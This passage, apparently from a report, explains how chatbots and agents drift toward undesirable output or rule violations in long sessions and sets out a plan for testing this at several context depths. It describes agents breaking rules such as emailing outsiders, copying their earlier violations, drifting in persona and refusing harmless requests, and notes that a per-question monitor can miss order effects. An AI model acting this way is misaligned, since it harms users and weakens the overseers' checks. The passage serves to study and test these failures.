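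The test was easier than this success rate suggests. The formula had to predict only "immediately" or "later", not the number of phrases, and each prediction used the first token of the model's actual answer. Johnson and Huo compared the result with the 50% expected from guessing, but always predicting the more common outcome could score higher. The models were base models without safety training. When the researchers judged whole sentences instead of tokens, both disagreements with the formula involved negation, because "flat" and "not flat" produce similar vectors.

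The formula also simplifies how models work. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends it to several layers, but the derivation still leaves out token order and the learned matrices that real attention heads apply.

To test the idea on long conversations, Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the 19 users in Moore, Anthis and colleagues' chat logs. The share of earlier content that was undesirable was the strongest predictor of whether the chatbot's next message would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message just before it had an odds ratio of 2.7, while conversation length had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17).

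This analysis used labels on the messages rather than the formula's vectors, so it doesn't test the formula directly. Copying, which Robinette and colleagues found in controlled conversations, would produce much the same pattern. The result also makes it more likely that GPT-5.4 did worse in *DelusionEval* because of the content of the extra messages rather than their number.

The order of questions can affect whether a model's answers are acceptable. Physicists asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. According to Europa Press, all the answers were undesirable in one order and all were acceptable in the other. A monitor that checked each question separately could miss this effect.

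Johnson and Huo suggest building the formula into phones as a warning light. Someone would first have to choose example phrases for every kind of harm, and the software would need access to the model's internal states. For commercial chatbots, the evidence so far is mostly that the formula resembles patterns in published reports of harm.

### A monitoring plan

A developer can combine several of these methods to test whether an agent follows its rules less reliably during long tasks. For example, if the agent must never email anyone outside the company, the developer can ask it to email an invoice to a supplier and use a program to check whether it tries.

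1. **Test the same trigger at several depths.** Save copies of real sessions at, for example, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Add the trigger to each copy, record the response and discard the copy, so that one test can't affect the next.
2. **Test a fresh context.** Give the agent the rule and the trigger with no earlier history.
3. **Test a history of the same length with neutral content.** This helps separate the effect of length from the effect of what happened in the session.
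4. **Ask for the rules.** Do this on a separate copy, because repeating the rule could remind the agent to follow it.
5. **Test a permitted version of the task.** Ask the agent to email the invoice to a colleague. This shows whether it can still use the tool and whether it has started refusing harmless requests.

Ding and colleagues used the first and third steps to measure persona drift, in one case at 12 points in a session of 9,643 agent steps. Drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, so comparing only early and late checkpoints would have missed it. Developers therefore need a baseline from outside the session, such as a fresh context. Ding and colleagues also looked more closely at the start of one session, where some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps.

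The choice of neutral content also matters. Ding and colleagues used meaningless filler, but shuffled real sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the models' manner about as much as the actual session did. A developer should therefore also test a history of ordinary, unrelated work. If it has the same effect as the real session, the particular events of that session are not the cause.

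The number of trials needed depends on the size of the change the developer wants to detect. Even if the true violation rate were 5.4%, a developer would have a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 54 trials, since (1 − 0.054)^54 is about 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, giving 5.6%. Chen found no violations with the full history in 27 runs per model, which by the exact calculation is compatible with a true rate of up to 10.5% for any one model.

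Detecting a difference between two depths takes more trials. The table gives the number needed at each depth for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Early violation rate | Late violation rate | Trials at each depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,320 |
| 2% | 5% | About 590 |
| 2% | 10% | About 140 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |

These figures assume independent trials. If the 590 trials consisted of 59 copies from each of ten sessions, results from the same session would tend to be similar. Even a correlation of 0.05 within sessions would make the 590 trials only about as informative as 150 independent ones. It is therefore better to use more sessions and take fewer copies from each. To limit the cost, the developer can run the full number of trials in the fresh context and at the greatest depth, and fewer at the depths in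 between to see the shape of the curve.

### Telling the causes apart

The next table uses invented numbers to show the results the plan might produce if each cause acted alone. The neutral history is one that the software has not compacted.

| Cause | Violations, fresh context | Violations, late in a real session | Violations, neutral history | Repeats the rule correctly | Completes the permitted task |
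|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2% | 30% | 2% | 5% | 95% |
| Overriding | 2% | 30% | 2% | 97% | 95% |
| Weakening with length | 2% | 30% | 28% | 97% | 95% |
| General loss of ability | 2% | 30% | 25% | 60% | 45% |
| Training-time erosion | 30% | 30% | 30% | 97% | 95% |

Deletion is the easiest cause to confirm, because the developer can search the agent's current context for the rule. If the rule is missing and restoring it reduces violations, deletion probably caused them. If the rule is present but the agent can't repeat it, the agent has failed to retrieve it, and shortening the context may help more than adding another copy.

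Overriding means something in the session outweighs a rule the agent can still repeat. This could be pressure from the user or the agent's own earlier violations. To tell which, the developer can replace the earlier violations with compliant actions and run the trigger again. If the agent then follows the rule, it was probably copying its earlier violations.

A general loss of ability can look like a loss of safety, because a confused agent may email the wrong person. It can also hide a loss of safety, as it did for Grok 4 Fast in Hadeliya and colleagues' experiment, because an agent that no longer uses its tools correctly may try to break a rule and fail. Developers should therefore count attempted and completed violations separately.

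A high violation rate in a fresh context suggests that the problem is in the model's weights, but the model may never have followed the rule reliably. To find out whether the latest training eroded the behaviour, the developer would need to run the same test on a copy saved before that training.
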